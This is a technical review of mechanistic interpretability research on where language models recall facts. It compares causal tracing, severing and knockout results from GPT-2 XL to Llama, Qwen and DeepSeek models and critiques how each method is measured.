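# Where language models recall facts: replications of the mid-layer MLP finding across model families and sizes

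## The finding in GPT-2 XL and what a replication must show

Factual recall in a language model is the process that leads from a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" to the correct next word, "Seattle". What the model can reproduce about the Space Needle depends on numerical weights rather than a table of facts. Training adjusts these weights until the model assigns high probability to the words that follow in its training text. Researchers want to know which weights the model uses to recall a fact and when in the computation it uses them, partly because someone who knows where a fact is stored might be able to correct it without retraining the whole model.

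The best-known answer concerns one model, GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights in 48 layers. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) reported that feed-forward modules in the middle layers do much of the recall at one position in the text, the end of the subject's name. Other groups have since repeated the experiment on models from many other families, and their results agree only in part. The details of the original measurement matter because later studies changed some of its small choices.

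### Tokens, layers and modules

GPT-2 XL is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "Needle", for instance, may become "Need" and "le". Each token starts out as a vector of numbers, its embedding. The vectors then pass through the layers in order, and the vector that a token has after a given layer is its hidden state. For a single token, layer l makes this update:

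h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l−1) is the hidden state from the layer below, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention module, and m(l) is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron) module, a small feed-forward network. The attention module moves information between tokens by computing a(l) from the hidden states of the token itself and the tokens before it. The MLP module processes each token separately. It multiplies a normalised copy of the token's vector by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

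Each module only adds to the hidden state, so the state at layer 15 is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all modules up to that layer. A token's hidden state can reflect only that token and the ones before it. In the example, "le" is the first token whose hidden state can reflect the whole name "Space Needle", but it cannot reflect the later words "is in downtown". If the model recalls "Seattle" through that token, it must have assembled something about the Space Needle there without any input from the words that indicate that the answer is a location.

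Meng and colleagues number layers from 0 in their results, so the layers of GPT-2 XL run from 0 to 47. A layer's relative depth is its index divided by the number of layers, which allows rough comparison between models with different numbers of layers.

### Facts, prompts and CounterFact

Meng and colleagues write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, location, Seattle). The prompt expresses the subject and relation in ordinary language, and the model has to supply the object. They built CounterFact, a dataset of such triples, from ParaRel, an earlier collection of paraphrased prompts. CounterFact has 21,919 records, with 20,391 different subjects and 749 different objects. It averages 645 records per relation, which implies about 34 relations. Each record pairs the true object with a false one, such as "medicine" for Pierre Curie's field, because the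 dataset is mainly meant to test whether an editing method can make a model assert something new, but causal tracing doesn't require the false object.

The group traced a selected sample of facts. They let GPT-2 XL continue CounterFact prompts, always choosing the most probable token, and kept the texts in which the correct object appeared before any other capitalised word. They cut each text just before the object and drew 1,000 of these prompts at random. GPT-2 XL gives the correct token an average probability of 27.0% on them. A "known" fact here is therefore one that the model completes correctly, though it may give the answer a probability well below 50%.

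Later studies reuse this material and keep the three runs at the core of the method. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, start from a list of 1,209 such facts and keep those that each of their models completes correctly, so the sample differs between models. Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, convert the prompts into synthetic speech to trace recall in a model that accepts spoken input.

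### The three runs

Causal tracing passes one prompt through the model three times.

In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" without interference. The experimenter stores all hidden states and module outputs and records the probability the model assigns to "Seattle".

In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer. Meng and colleagues used Gaussian noise with three times the measured standard deviation of token embeddings, and repeated each run with ten samples of noise. The words "is in downtown" stay intact, but the subject is now unrecognisable, so the probability of "Seattle" drops.

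In the restored run, the experimenter keeps the noise but replaces the corrupted activation at one chosen token and layer with the clean one from the first run, then lets the model compute the rest as usual. If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, the restored activation carries information that matters for the answer.

Writing P for the probability of the correct object, three quantities follow:

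- total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)
- indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)
- normalised indirect effect = [P(restored) − P(corrupted)] / [P(clean) − P(corrupted)]

The vocabulary comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical framework for estimating how much of a cause's influence passes through an intermediate variable. Here the cause is the subject's name, and the intermediate variable, or mediator, is the activation that the experimenter restores. The average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean of the indirect effect over many facts.

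The normalised version is 0 when restoration has no effect and 1 when it recovers the full clean probability. It allows comparison between models whose clean and corrupted probabilities differ. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, call it the fractional tracing effect, while *Moir* (2026), a paper on knowledge editing, calls it the "indirect effect". Figures from *Moir* are therefore on a different scale from the AIE figures of Meng and colleagues, even though both are called indirect effects.

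### What the traces of GPT-2 XL showed

Adding noise to the subject cut the average probability of the correct token from 27.0% to 8.47%. Meng and colleagues report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points (the rounded figures would give 18.5). The table below lists the main peaks, and its last column divides each AIE by 18.6.

| Restored activation | Token | Layer | AIE, in points | Share of total effect |
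|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| Ten neighbouring MLP outputs | Last subject token | Window around 17 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ten neighbouring attention outputs | Last subject token | Not stated | 1.6 | 9% |
| Ten neighbouring attention outputs | Last prompt token | Window around 32 | about 8.0 | 43% |

Meng and colleagues report a restored probability of 16.5% for the bottom row, and the AIE follows by subtraction. The shares need not add up to 100% because the mediators overlap. The hidden state at layer 15 contains the MLP outputs of the layers below it, and attention near layer 32 can pass on what those outputs have added.

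The hidden-state figure is slightly inconsistent with the appendix. An AIE of 8.7 points implies a restored probability of about 17.2%, but the appendix gives 15.0% for the same peak. It also gives 15.0% for the MLP windows, where that value closely fits the AIE of 6.6 points, so the hidden-state entry may be a mistake. If 15.0% were correct, the hidden-state share would fall from 47% to about 35%, but the ordering of MLP and attention at the last subject token would not change.

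The effect is strong at two sites. The early site is the last subject token in the early-to-middle layers, and the late site is the last prompt token in the later layers. The early site was the new finding. Meng and colleagues regarded the late site as unsurprising, since the model predicts its answer from that token.

Averages by layer hide some variation between facts. When Meng and colleagues chose the most effective hidden state at the last subject token separately for each fact, the restored probability averaged 19.5%, well above the average for any fixed layer. Picking the maximum always inflates the average somewhat, but one would also expect a gap if different facts peak at different layers.

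The 47% figure is a ratio of two averages, but several later studies compute the normalised effect for each fact and then average those ratios. In an invented example with two facts, the first has a clean probability of 0.80, a corrupted probability of 0.10 and a restored probability of 0.45, so restoration closes half the gap. The second goes from 0.06 to 0.04 and back to 0.06, which closes all of a tiny gap. The average of the ratios is 75%, but the average indirect effect (0.185) divided by the average total effect (0.36) is 51%. An average of ratios gives facts with small gaps the same weight as any others, which can make it erratic. For this reason, Park and Jo, who average the ratios, leave out facts with a clean probability below 0.1 when they compare models at equal confidence. A normalised peak of 70% in a newer model therefore does not by itself show that the model's recall is more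 concentrated than GPT-2 XL's.

### Why ten layers at a time

The table compares single hidden states with groups of ten module outputs. Meng and colleagues first tried restoring a single MLP or attention output and found that this generally had a negligible effect. This is plausible given the update equation, because a clean hidden state replaces the whole running sum, while a clean MLP output replaces only one term and leaves the rest corrupted. They concluded that the decisive information builds up over several layers, so they restored a window from four layers below the chosen layer to five above it. The MLP peak "at layer 17" therefore refers to the combined effect of restoring layers 13 to 22.

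Restoring several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of restoring each one alone. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL one layer at a time, summed the effects over neighbouring layers, and compared the sums with the effect of restoring the same number of layers jointly. For windows of three, five and ten layers, joint restoration gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums. The single-layer curve had only a weak peak, near layer 15. They suggest that a clean window may keep corrupted information from spreading within it, or that its layers may jointly carry out some computation that no single layer performs. Under either explanation, the AIE of 6.6 points is the effect of restoring the whole window and does not measure what layer 17 does by itself.

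A window of fixed length also covers a larger share of a shallower model. Ten layers are 21% of GPT-2 XL but 36% of a 28-layer model, which makes peak depth harder to compare between models.

Meng and colleagues' second line of evidence for the role of the MLP modules was a severing test. They restored a single clean hidden state at the last subject token but froze the MLP outputs at that token in their corrupted state, so that later MLP modules could not respond to the restored information. Hidden states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention modules instead produced no such difference between layers. The natural interpretation is that a clean state low in the network helps only because the MLP modules above it process it, and that by the upper layers this processing has already happened.

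### Four claims that a replication can test

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed the localised factual association hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, middle-layer MLP modules take in a representation of the subject and output properties of it, these outputs accumulate, and attention in higher layers copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt. The hypothesis contains four empirical claims, and a model may satisfy some but not others.

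The claim about token position is that the early effect concentrates at the last subject token. Testing this requires restoring activations at every position, since a study that traces only the last subject token can't show that the effect is weaker elsewhere. That token might stand out merely because it is the last one with noise on it. Meng and colleagues checked this by corrupting the following token as well, and the peak stayed where it was. Even in GPT-2 XL, the claim holds only on average. For "Windows Media Player" the decisive token is "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric the word "Electric" hardly matters.

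To replicate the claim that MLP outputs have a larger effect than attention outputs at that position (6.6 points versus 1.6 in GPT-2 XL), a study has to trace the two modules separately or run the severing test. Tracing hidden states is not enough, because a hidden state combines the outputs of both modules.

The third claim is about depth. The peaks at layers 15 and 17 have relative depths of 0.31 and 0.35, about a third of the way up. "Middle layers" is vague, but a peak in the first tenth of another model's layers would contradict it even if the token and the module were the same. The shape of the curve also matters, since a wide plateau is much weaker evidence for a specific location than a narrow peak.

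The last claim is that attention dominates at the final token of the prompt. Its effect peaks near layer 32, at a relative depth of 0.67. A replication can test this claim by comparing the effects of attention and MLP outputs at that token. A strong effect of hidden states there would not confirm the claim, because restoring the last hidden state returns the clean probability by construction.

All four tests require noise that disrupts the model's predictions enough. With noise of only one standard deviation, Meng and colleagues found total effects so small that indirect effects were hard to make out. Uniform noise, and noise matched to the mean and covariance of the embeddings, produced effects that were smaller than those of their standard noise but still usable. They also traced GPT-J and GPT-NeoX with noise adjusted to each model's embeddings and found a similar overall pattern. Other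 choices, such as the metric and the sample of facts, can change the results within a single model.

### Mediation of recall and storage in weights

When restoring an activation brings "Seattle" back, that activation mediates the recall, meaning that the information passing through that point was enough to change the answer. This does not show that the weights there store the fact. For example, the hidden state at layer 5 of the token "le" might encode only which building the prompt is about, not its location. Restoring it would still raise the probability of "Seattle", because modules in higher layers could use the building's identity to retrieve its location. The severing test suggests that the low layers of GPT-2 XL work roughly this way. The same doubt applies less strongly to the MLP windows, whose outputs might contain the location or only a more precise identification of the subject.

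Meng and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment on the weights. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the second matrix of one MLP module so that the vector representing a subject produces a new output. They applied it at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL to 7,500 CounterFact records. The edited model preferred the new object in 100% of cases, after rounding, and for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. It still preferred the true object for 75.4% of prompts about similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before editing. They took this as confirmation that middle-layer MLP modules store facts.

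Hase and colleagues showed that a successful edit at a layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there beforehand. For 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. If edits work by overwriting a stored fact, they should work best where the tracing effect is largest. At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. ROME also scored above 96% at every layer they tried except the last, so an edit can evidently succeed where the tracing effect is small. Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with revealing the role in recall of MLP representations at the last subject token, but they treat the best place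 to intervene as a different question.

More recent work makes a single place of storage even less likely. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for small sets of layers that suffice to process the subject's tokens, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Most facts needed several layers, which were often not adjacent. For 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen, the search also found a second set of layers, usually deeper in the network, that led to the correct answer. The paper leaves open whether the models use these alternative routes in an undisturbed run. But if the routes exist at all, a peak in a causal trace marks a point that recall can pass through, and the weights that hold the fact may be spread over many layers around it.

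## The first extension: GPT-2 Medium and Large, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B

Meng and colleagues ran the first replications themselves, tracing four more models in an appendix to their 2022 paper. The models range from 334 million to 20 billion weights. GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large are smaller versions of GPT-2 XL. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B come from EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models. These two differ from GPT-2 in design, so tracing them tests the effect of design as well as size.

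In GPT-2, the MLP module of a layer reads the hidden state after the attention module of the same layer has added its output. In GPT-J, both modules read the state from the layer below:

- GPT-2: m(l) = MLP[h(l−1) + a(l)]
- GPT-J: m(l) = MLP[h(l−1)]

Information that attention brings in at layer l of GPT-J therefore reaches an MLP module at layer l + 1 at the earliest. Each layer still adds the attention and MLP outputs to the hidden state, so causal tracing needs no adaptation. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the paper that introduced the largest of the four models, describes the model's architecture as almost identical to GPT-J's. GPT-NeoX also uses rotary embeddings, which make attention between two tokens depend on their distance, whereas GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the text.

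### The same prompts with rescaled noise

For the two EleutherAI models, Meng and colleagues reused the prompts from the GPT-2 XL experiment, removing those for which the larger model predicted a different object. They also adjusted the noise to match the scale of each model's embeddings.

| Model | Weights | Layers | Noise | Ten layers as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 334 million | 24 | Not stated | 42% |
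| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 36 | Not stated | 28% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | About 0.1 | 21% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 28 | 0.025 | 36% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 44 | 0.03 | 23% |

Because the prompts are nearly the same, a difference between two traces is unlikely to come from a difference in facts. The drawback is that the sample includes only facts that GPT-2 XL can recall. GPT-NeoX has about thirteen times as many weights and can presumably recall many rarer facts, but its trace shows only how it recalls facts that a much smaller model can too.

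The noise has to be rescaled because GPT-J's embeddings vary much less than GPT-2 XL's. If Meng and colleagues' GPT-J setting of 0.025 is three standard deviations of that model's embeddings, their GPT-2 XL setting of 0.1 would be twelve. Hase and colleagues, whose main experiments use GPT-J, report a noise level of 0.094, nearly four times the original GPT-J setting, so their GPT-J traces may not be directly comparable with the original ones.

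### What recurred

The early site appeared again in all four models, where MLP outputs at the last subject token had a large indirect effect. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, the hidden states with strong effects also clustered at that token, and attention again dominated at the last token of the prompt. The claims about token position, MLP modules and the late site therefore held in a first test outside GPT-2.

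Meng and colleagues present this evidence mostly as heatmaps and curves, and give no peak AIE, total effect or clean probability for any of the four models. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP effect at the last subject token was about four times the attention effect, but they don't report enough to calculate this ratio for GPT-NeoX. Their wording suggests it may be lower. They call the role of the MLP modules at the early site "dominant" in an earlier version of the appendix, which covers only GPT-J, but "large" in the later version, which adds GPT-NeoX.

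They also point out that the similar traces help explain why their editing method, ROME, works on GPT-J. After ROME edits for 2,000 CounterFact records, GPT-J gave the new object a higher probability than the original in 99.9% of cases and for 99.1% of paraphrased prompts. But this adds little evidence for the early site, because Hase and colleagues showed that ROME works at almost any layer of GPT-J.

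### What changed

The layer with the strongest effect differed from model to model. Meng and colleagues do not list the peaks, but the layers they later chose to edit roughly indicate where they were. They edited layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J and 6 to 10 in GPT-NeoX, at relative depths of 0.11 to 0.29 and 0.14 to 0.23. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP effect peaked at 0.35, and they edited layer 18, at 0.38. The site in the EleutherAI models thus lies mostly in the lowest quarter of the network, which is earlier than "middle layers" suggests.

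GPT-NeoX also showed negative effects at the subject tokens before the last one. Restoring a clean hidden state there made the correct answer even less likely than in the corrupted run. In GPT-2 XL, restoring such states had only low effects. Meng and colleagues offer no explanation. Part of a name might mislead the model more than no name at all. For example, a clean "Space" followed by noise might suggest a space centre and make "Houston" more likely. If so, a larger model could be misled more because it infers more from the fragment.

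They also note that attention modules with strong effects appear in earlier layers in GPT-NeoX. They do not specify the token, so the remark could refer to the late site or to the last subject token. A difference at the last subject token matters more for the original hypothesis, which held that MLP modules did most of the processing there. In both GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the very first layers had a clearly visible effect at that token.

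### Does early attention come from having fewer layers?

Meng and colleagues give two possible reasons for the early attention effect. One is that the attention weights of these models may play a larger part in storing facts, which would be a real departure from the hypothesis. The other, which they develop further, concerns the number of layers.

The MLP modules at the last subject token cannot look up the Space Needle until attention has brought in the earlier tokens of its name. A 48-layer model can spread this work over many layers, so no group of attention modules matters very much. The suggested explanation for shallower models is that they have to finish within a layer or two, so restoring those few attention modules has a strong effect. On this account, early attention assembles the name and the MLP modules still recall the fact.

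The explanation fits GPT-J, which has 28 layers, much better than GPT-NeoX, which has only four fewer layers than GPT-2 XL. It also implies that GPT-2 Medium, the shallowest of these models, should show the effect at least as strongly as GPT-J. Meng and colleagues report no such effect there. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) later found no clear early attention effect in GPT-2 Medium but did find one in the deeper GPT-2 Large.

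These traces can't show that the gathering takes only a layer or two, because even the lowest ten-layer restoration window, cut off at the bottom of the network, covers layers 0 to 5. The window could also create part of the difference between models. If every model used the first third of its layers to assemble the name, that would be 16 layers in GPT-2 XL and about nine in GPT-J. A single window could restore all nine in GPT-J but only ten of the 16 in GPT-2 XL, so the effect would look stronger in GPT-J even though the proportions are the same. This can't explain the GPT-NeoX result, because a third of that network is about 15 layers, more than one window can restore.

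GPT-J and GPT-NeoX do share parallel modules and rotary embeddings. With parallel modules, an MLP module receives the pieces of the name one layer later, which might favour models that gather them at once. Rotary embeddings might make it easier to attend to the token just before. Both ideas are speculative, and comparing four models that differ in size, depth and design at the same time can't separate them.

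### Severing the modules in GPT-J

In October 2022, the group tested directly whether attention at the subject helps to recall the fact. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, a method that edits thousands of facts at once by spreading the changes over several MLP modules. To decide which modules to edit in GPT-J, the group traced the model again, this time with 501 facts that GPT-J itself completes correctly. With the other settings unchanged, they found the same two sites and the same strong attention effect in the earliest layers. The pattern in GPT-J therefore does not depend on choosing facts that GPT-2 XL knows.

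They then repeated the severing test from the GPT-2 XL study at the last subject token. Severing attention did not shift the curve. Severing the MLP modules removed much of the effect of states in the lower layers, and the gap between the two curves shrank after layer 8. They took layers 3 to 8, where the gap was largest, as the ones that matter for recall. They had placed a similar changeover in GPT-2 XL at about layer 18, a relative depth of 0.38, compared with 0.29 in GPT-J. These results are averages, and Hase and colleagues found many individual facts in GPT-J whose MLP effect peaks outside layers 3 to 8.

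Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues concluded that attention is not an important mediator of recall at the last subject token, and that the early attention effect probably reflects GPT-J recognising a multi-token name. The part of their conclusion about MLPs is well supported, since a clean state low in the network evidently needs the MLP modules above it to have its full effect.

The evidence about attention is weaker than it looks, because the test treats the two types of module unequally. In the restored run, only one hidden state is clean. An MLP module reads only the token it works on, so after the restoration it receives clean input, and freezing it removes a useful response. An attention module at the same position also reads the earlier subject tokens, such as "Space", which are still noisy. It could not gather the name correctly even if it were not frozen, so freezing it has little effect.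 The flat curve is therefore equally consistent with attention contributing nothing at the subject and with attention making an essential contribution before the restored state. Restoring the attention outputs themselves, which produced the strong early effect, does capture that earlier contribution.

The test narrows down what early attention can be doing. Once the last subject token has a clean state, that state affects the answer mainly through MLP modules. If attention had retrieved the whole answer in the first layers, a clean state just above them should have kept its effect without the MLP modules, but on average it didn't. This supports the idea that attention gathers the name, whether or not the number of layers explains why it does so early. This evidence is missing for GPT-NeoX, the other model with strong early attention, because the group did not publish the same test for it.

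### When the last subject token is not decisive

The averages also hide facts that break the rule about token position. Meng and colleagues show this in individual traces of GPT-2 XL, two of which involve Microsoft products. For "NTFS", a file system whose name the model reads letter by letter, the MLP outputs at the last letter are decisive for the answer "Microsoft". For "Windows Media Player", the prediction depends on the first word, and some of the information seems to pass through attention at "Media".

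The likely reason is that "Windows" is enough to identify the answer. A model needs to process the end of a name first only if the answer depends on the whole name. The same explanation fits Mitsubishi Electric, whose first word is enough to point to Tokyo. These cases contradict the claim about position but not the one about modules, since an MLP lookup still appears to happen, but at an earlier token.

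Other exceptions may not involve factual recall. When GPT-2 XL predicts where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token is "Madame". The title alone suggests that she was French and died in France, so the model could answer correctly without recalling anything about her. In another trace, no MLP window within the subject's name is decisive, and the model seems to rely on the word "performing" in the prompt to guess that a musician plays the piano. The selection procedure doesn't exclude such prompts because it checks only whether the answer is right.

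Meng and colleagues do not count these exceptions, but two of their averages suggest how much facts vary. With the best fixed choice of token and layer, restoring ten MLP outputs raised the average probability of the correct answer to 15.0%. When they picked the best MLP window separately for each prompt, the average reached 23.6%, close to the clean value of 27.0%. As with the hidden states, part of this gain comes from picking the maximum, and part may come from facts that peak at another layer rather than another token. Still, for a typical fact, some run of MLP outputs restores most of the lost probability, and that run is often not the one at the average peak.

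This variation affects comparisons between models even when the prompts are identical. A larger model may have stored where Madame de Montesson died, while a smaller one predicts the place from her title. Their traces would then differ at the subject tokens, although both models recall stored facts in the same way.

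## Seventeen models compared: GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek

The first replications covered only GPT-2 and two EleutherAI models. In 2025, Choe and colleagues widened the comparison to 17 models with between 124 million and 14 billion weights. Five are GPT models (four sizes of GPT-2, and GPT-J), three belong to Meta's Llama 3 family, and five belong to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The other four come from DeepSeek, which took three Qwen models and one Llama model and trained them further on text from its larger reasoning model, R1. This is a form of distillation, and it leaves a model's architecture unchanged.

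For each model, the group used 100 CounterFact prompts that the model completes correctly, a tenth of the original sample for GPT-2 XL. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the subjects' embeddings. The group presents its traces as heatmaps and gives no clean or corrupted probabilities, so readers cannot normalise the effects. The paper also does not state how many neighbouring layers were in a restoration window. The calculations below assume ten, a reasonable guess because the group adapted the original code.

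### Restoration

In the GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token had a strong effect, as in the original study. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and the distilled Qwen model of the same size, restoring early attention outputs at that token had the strong effect instead. Choe and colleagues conclude that in Qwen-based models, early attention contributes more to recall than MLP modules do. If they are right, the claim that MLP outputs have the larger effect at the last subject token does not hold for the Qwen family.

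In their appendix, which covers the other sizes, they say only that attention and MLP modules contribute jointly in the early layers of the Qwen models. They give no peak values for either module, so it is unclear how often attention has the larger effect. Park and Jo found that early attention mattered less than the early MLP site in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and *Where Identity Lives* (2026) places MLP effects at the name tokens in two Qwen models that also accept images.

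Comparisons based on verbal descriptions of heatmaps are also unreliable. Meng and colleagues twice found a clearly visible early attention effect in GPT-J. Choe and colleagues traced the same model but, among the GPT models, mention such an effect only for GPT-2 Large.

The distilled Llama model shows no clear attention effect at the last subject token, while the distilled Qwen models show effects of both attention and MLP modules. DeepSeek trained all of them on R1's output, so the difference is unlikely to come from this training and probably comes from Qwen's design or original training. The three distilled models also add little independent confirmation, since they inherit most of what they share with Qwen.

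According to labels on one of the group's charts, the MLP effect peaks at layer 15 in GPT-2 XL (relative depth 0.31), close to the original result, but at layer 3 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B (0.19) and layer 4 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.14). The attention effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B also peaks at layer 4. A ten-layer window around that layer covers layers 0 to 9, so the attention responsible could be in any of them.

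The noise may also have distorted an effect this early in the network. Zhang and Nanda found that in GPT-2 Small, noise made a first-layer attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention module) appear to harm performance, even though the head helps the model work out who receives something in a sentence. They suspect that noise disrupts early layers most, because these read the noisy embeddings almost directly. Replacing the subject with another real name would be a useful check on the Qwen result, but Choe and colleagues used only noise.

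### Severing

In their second test, Choe and colleagues severed either the attention or the MLP modules at the last subject token. They did this first across the layers, then at the layers where each module's effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the AIE disappeared.

| Model | Drop with MLP severed | Drop with attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 69.52% | 31.32% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.40% | 10.82% |
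| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 83.55% | 8.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.60% | −0.14% |

These figures appear to contradict the restoration results. Restoring early attention outputs in Qwen2.5-1.5B does much to recover the answer, yet freezing attention reduces the effect by only 8%, and in the distilled version it doesn't reduce it at all. Freezing attention reduces the effect most in GPT-2 XL, where restoring early attention outputs had helped only a little.

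Choe and colleagues attribute this to rerouting, in which information blocked on one path through the attention modules may still arrive by another. An MLP module works on a single token and has no such alternative path. They conclude that severing does not properly suppress attention and that a different test is needed.

They are right that the test reveals little about attention, but a simpler reason is that the rest of the name stays noisy, so attention above the restored state has little clean input to lose. The same was true of GPT-J. One would expect a drop near zero whether early attention is essential or irrelevant.

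This objection does not apply to the MLP column, because the MLP modules do receive clean input. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, freezing them removes five-sixths of the effect. That is between the figures for GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, the two models that Choe and colleagues give as examples of recall through MLP modules. The appendix reports substantial drops from freezing the MLP modules in all four families.

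As in GPT-J, a clean state in a low layer evidently still depends on the MLP modules above it, so early attention has probably not retrieved the answer by that layer. The difference between 84% and 89% means little with 100 prompts and no confidence intervals, but a drop of this size is hard to explain if recall happens mainly through attention.

### What the Gini coefficient measures

To explain the mismatch between the two tests, Choe and colleagues calculated how unevenly the AIE is spread over the layers. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality:

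G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |AIE′(i) − AIE′(j)| / [2L × Σᵢ AIE′(i)]

Here L is the number of layers and AIE′(i) is the normalised effect for layer i. G is 0 if every layer has the same effect. If one layer has the entire effect, G is 1 − 1/L, or 0.96 in a 28-layer model.

Attention effects were highly concentrated in the Qwen-based models. In most GPT and Llama models, with the exception of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large, both attention and MLP effects were more evenly distributed. Choe and colleagues interpret the concentration in the Qwen-based models as evidence that attention plays the key role in their recall.

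But the coefficient measures how concentrated an effect is, not how large it is. Suppose attention raises the probability of the correct answer by one percentage point at a single layer, and MLP modules raise it by five percentage points at every layer. Attention then has a coefficient of 0.96 and the MLP modules have one of 0, although the MLP effect is larger at every layer.

Restoration windows distort the comparison further. If only one layer's module matters, its effect appears in every window that includes it. A layer in the middle of the network is in ten windows, but layer 0 is in only five, because windows can't extend below the first layer. If all these windows show the same effect, G equals 1 − k/L, where k is their number. In a 28-layer model, G is then 0.64 for a single decisive module in the middle and 0.82 for one at the bottom, so an effect in the first layers would look more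 concentrated for this reason alone.

The coefficient also depends on the number of layers. One decisive module in the middle gives a coefficient of 0.79 in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL but 0.38 in the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, so the more even distribution in the Llama model may partly reflect its small number of layers. The coefficient helps in choosing which layers to sever, but it can't show which type of module contributes more.

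### Knockout and the objects rate

The third test removes module outputs instead of restoring them. Choe and colleagues ran the clean prompt with the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token set to zero in five consecutive layers, and collected the model's 50 most probable output tokens. They repeated this for every starting layer.

They scored the tokens by the objects rate, which is the percentage of the 50 tokens that are valid, averaged over subjects. To collect plausible associated words for each subject, they retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs by keyword search and removed common words and word fragments. A token counts as valid if it is close in meaning to any of the remaining words. They measured closeness with Sentence-BERT, a model that turns text into vectors, and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. "Combat" and "fight" pass at 0.71, but "movie" and "cinema" fail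 at 0.68.

Knocking out early MLP modules substantially lowered the objects rate in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and its distilled counterpart, knocking out early attention also lowered it substantially. Choe and colleagues consider knockout a more reliable test of attention than severing, and conclude that Qwen stores a substantial portion of its facts in early attention layers.

The method comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They zeroed the MLP or attention outputs of ten layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, then converted the last subject token's hidden state at layer 40 into its 50 most probable tokens. Removing the early MLP outputs reduced the share of words associated with the subject by about 88%, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. Their version examines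 what the model has assembled at the subject, whereas Choe and colleagues score the final output, which also depends on processing between the subject and the end of the prompt.

A model can score well on both measures without giving the correct answer. After "The Space Needle is in downtown", words such as "tower" or "observation" would probably count as valid, although neither completes the sentence. If the model loses only "Seattle", the objects rate falls by at most two percentage points, because that is one token in 50. A large drop shows that the model has stopped producing words related to the subject, which is a much broader failure than forgetting one fact.

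Zeroing a module's output can also damage a model for unrelated reasons. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for an activation. The output may carry information about the language or the type of sentence as well as the subject. Zeroing removes all of it at once, so the resulting drop in performance doesn't show which part mattered.

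### Necessary for recall, but perhaps not the place of recall

Even a perfect knockout experiment would test something different from a restoration experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient to bring a behaviour back, while breaking it tests whether it is necessary, and neither result implies the other.

They illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and an MLP neuron in the next layer activates on the combination and produces "Prize". Breaking the attention head destroys the answer, although the link between the two words and "Prize" is in the neuron. Restoring the attention output alone would not recover the answer if "Peace" remained corrupted.

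Early attention in Qwen could work in a similar way. If attention brings "Space" to the last token of "Needle", removing it leaves later MLP modules with only a fragment of the name, which is too little to look up anything useful. Knockout would then lower the objects rate even if attention stored no facts. This account also fits the severing result, since the assembled name would still need the MLP modules above it. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proposes the same roles for attention and MLP modules in Dream-7B, a model initialised from Qwen2.5. Dream-7B shows a large attention effect in layers 0 to 5 as well as an early MLP effect.

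The best evidence against this account is Choe and colleagues' own experiment with short names. They built 100 prompts with single-token subjects and reworded them so that all the models they compared gave the same answers. If early attention merely assembled names, its effect should disappear on these prompts, because a single token needs no assembly. But Qwen2.5-1.5B and the distilled version still showed stronger early attention effects than the GPT models, while GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B still showed mainly early MLP effects.

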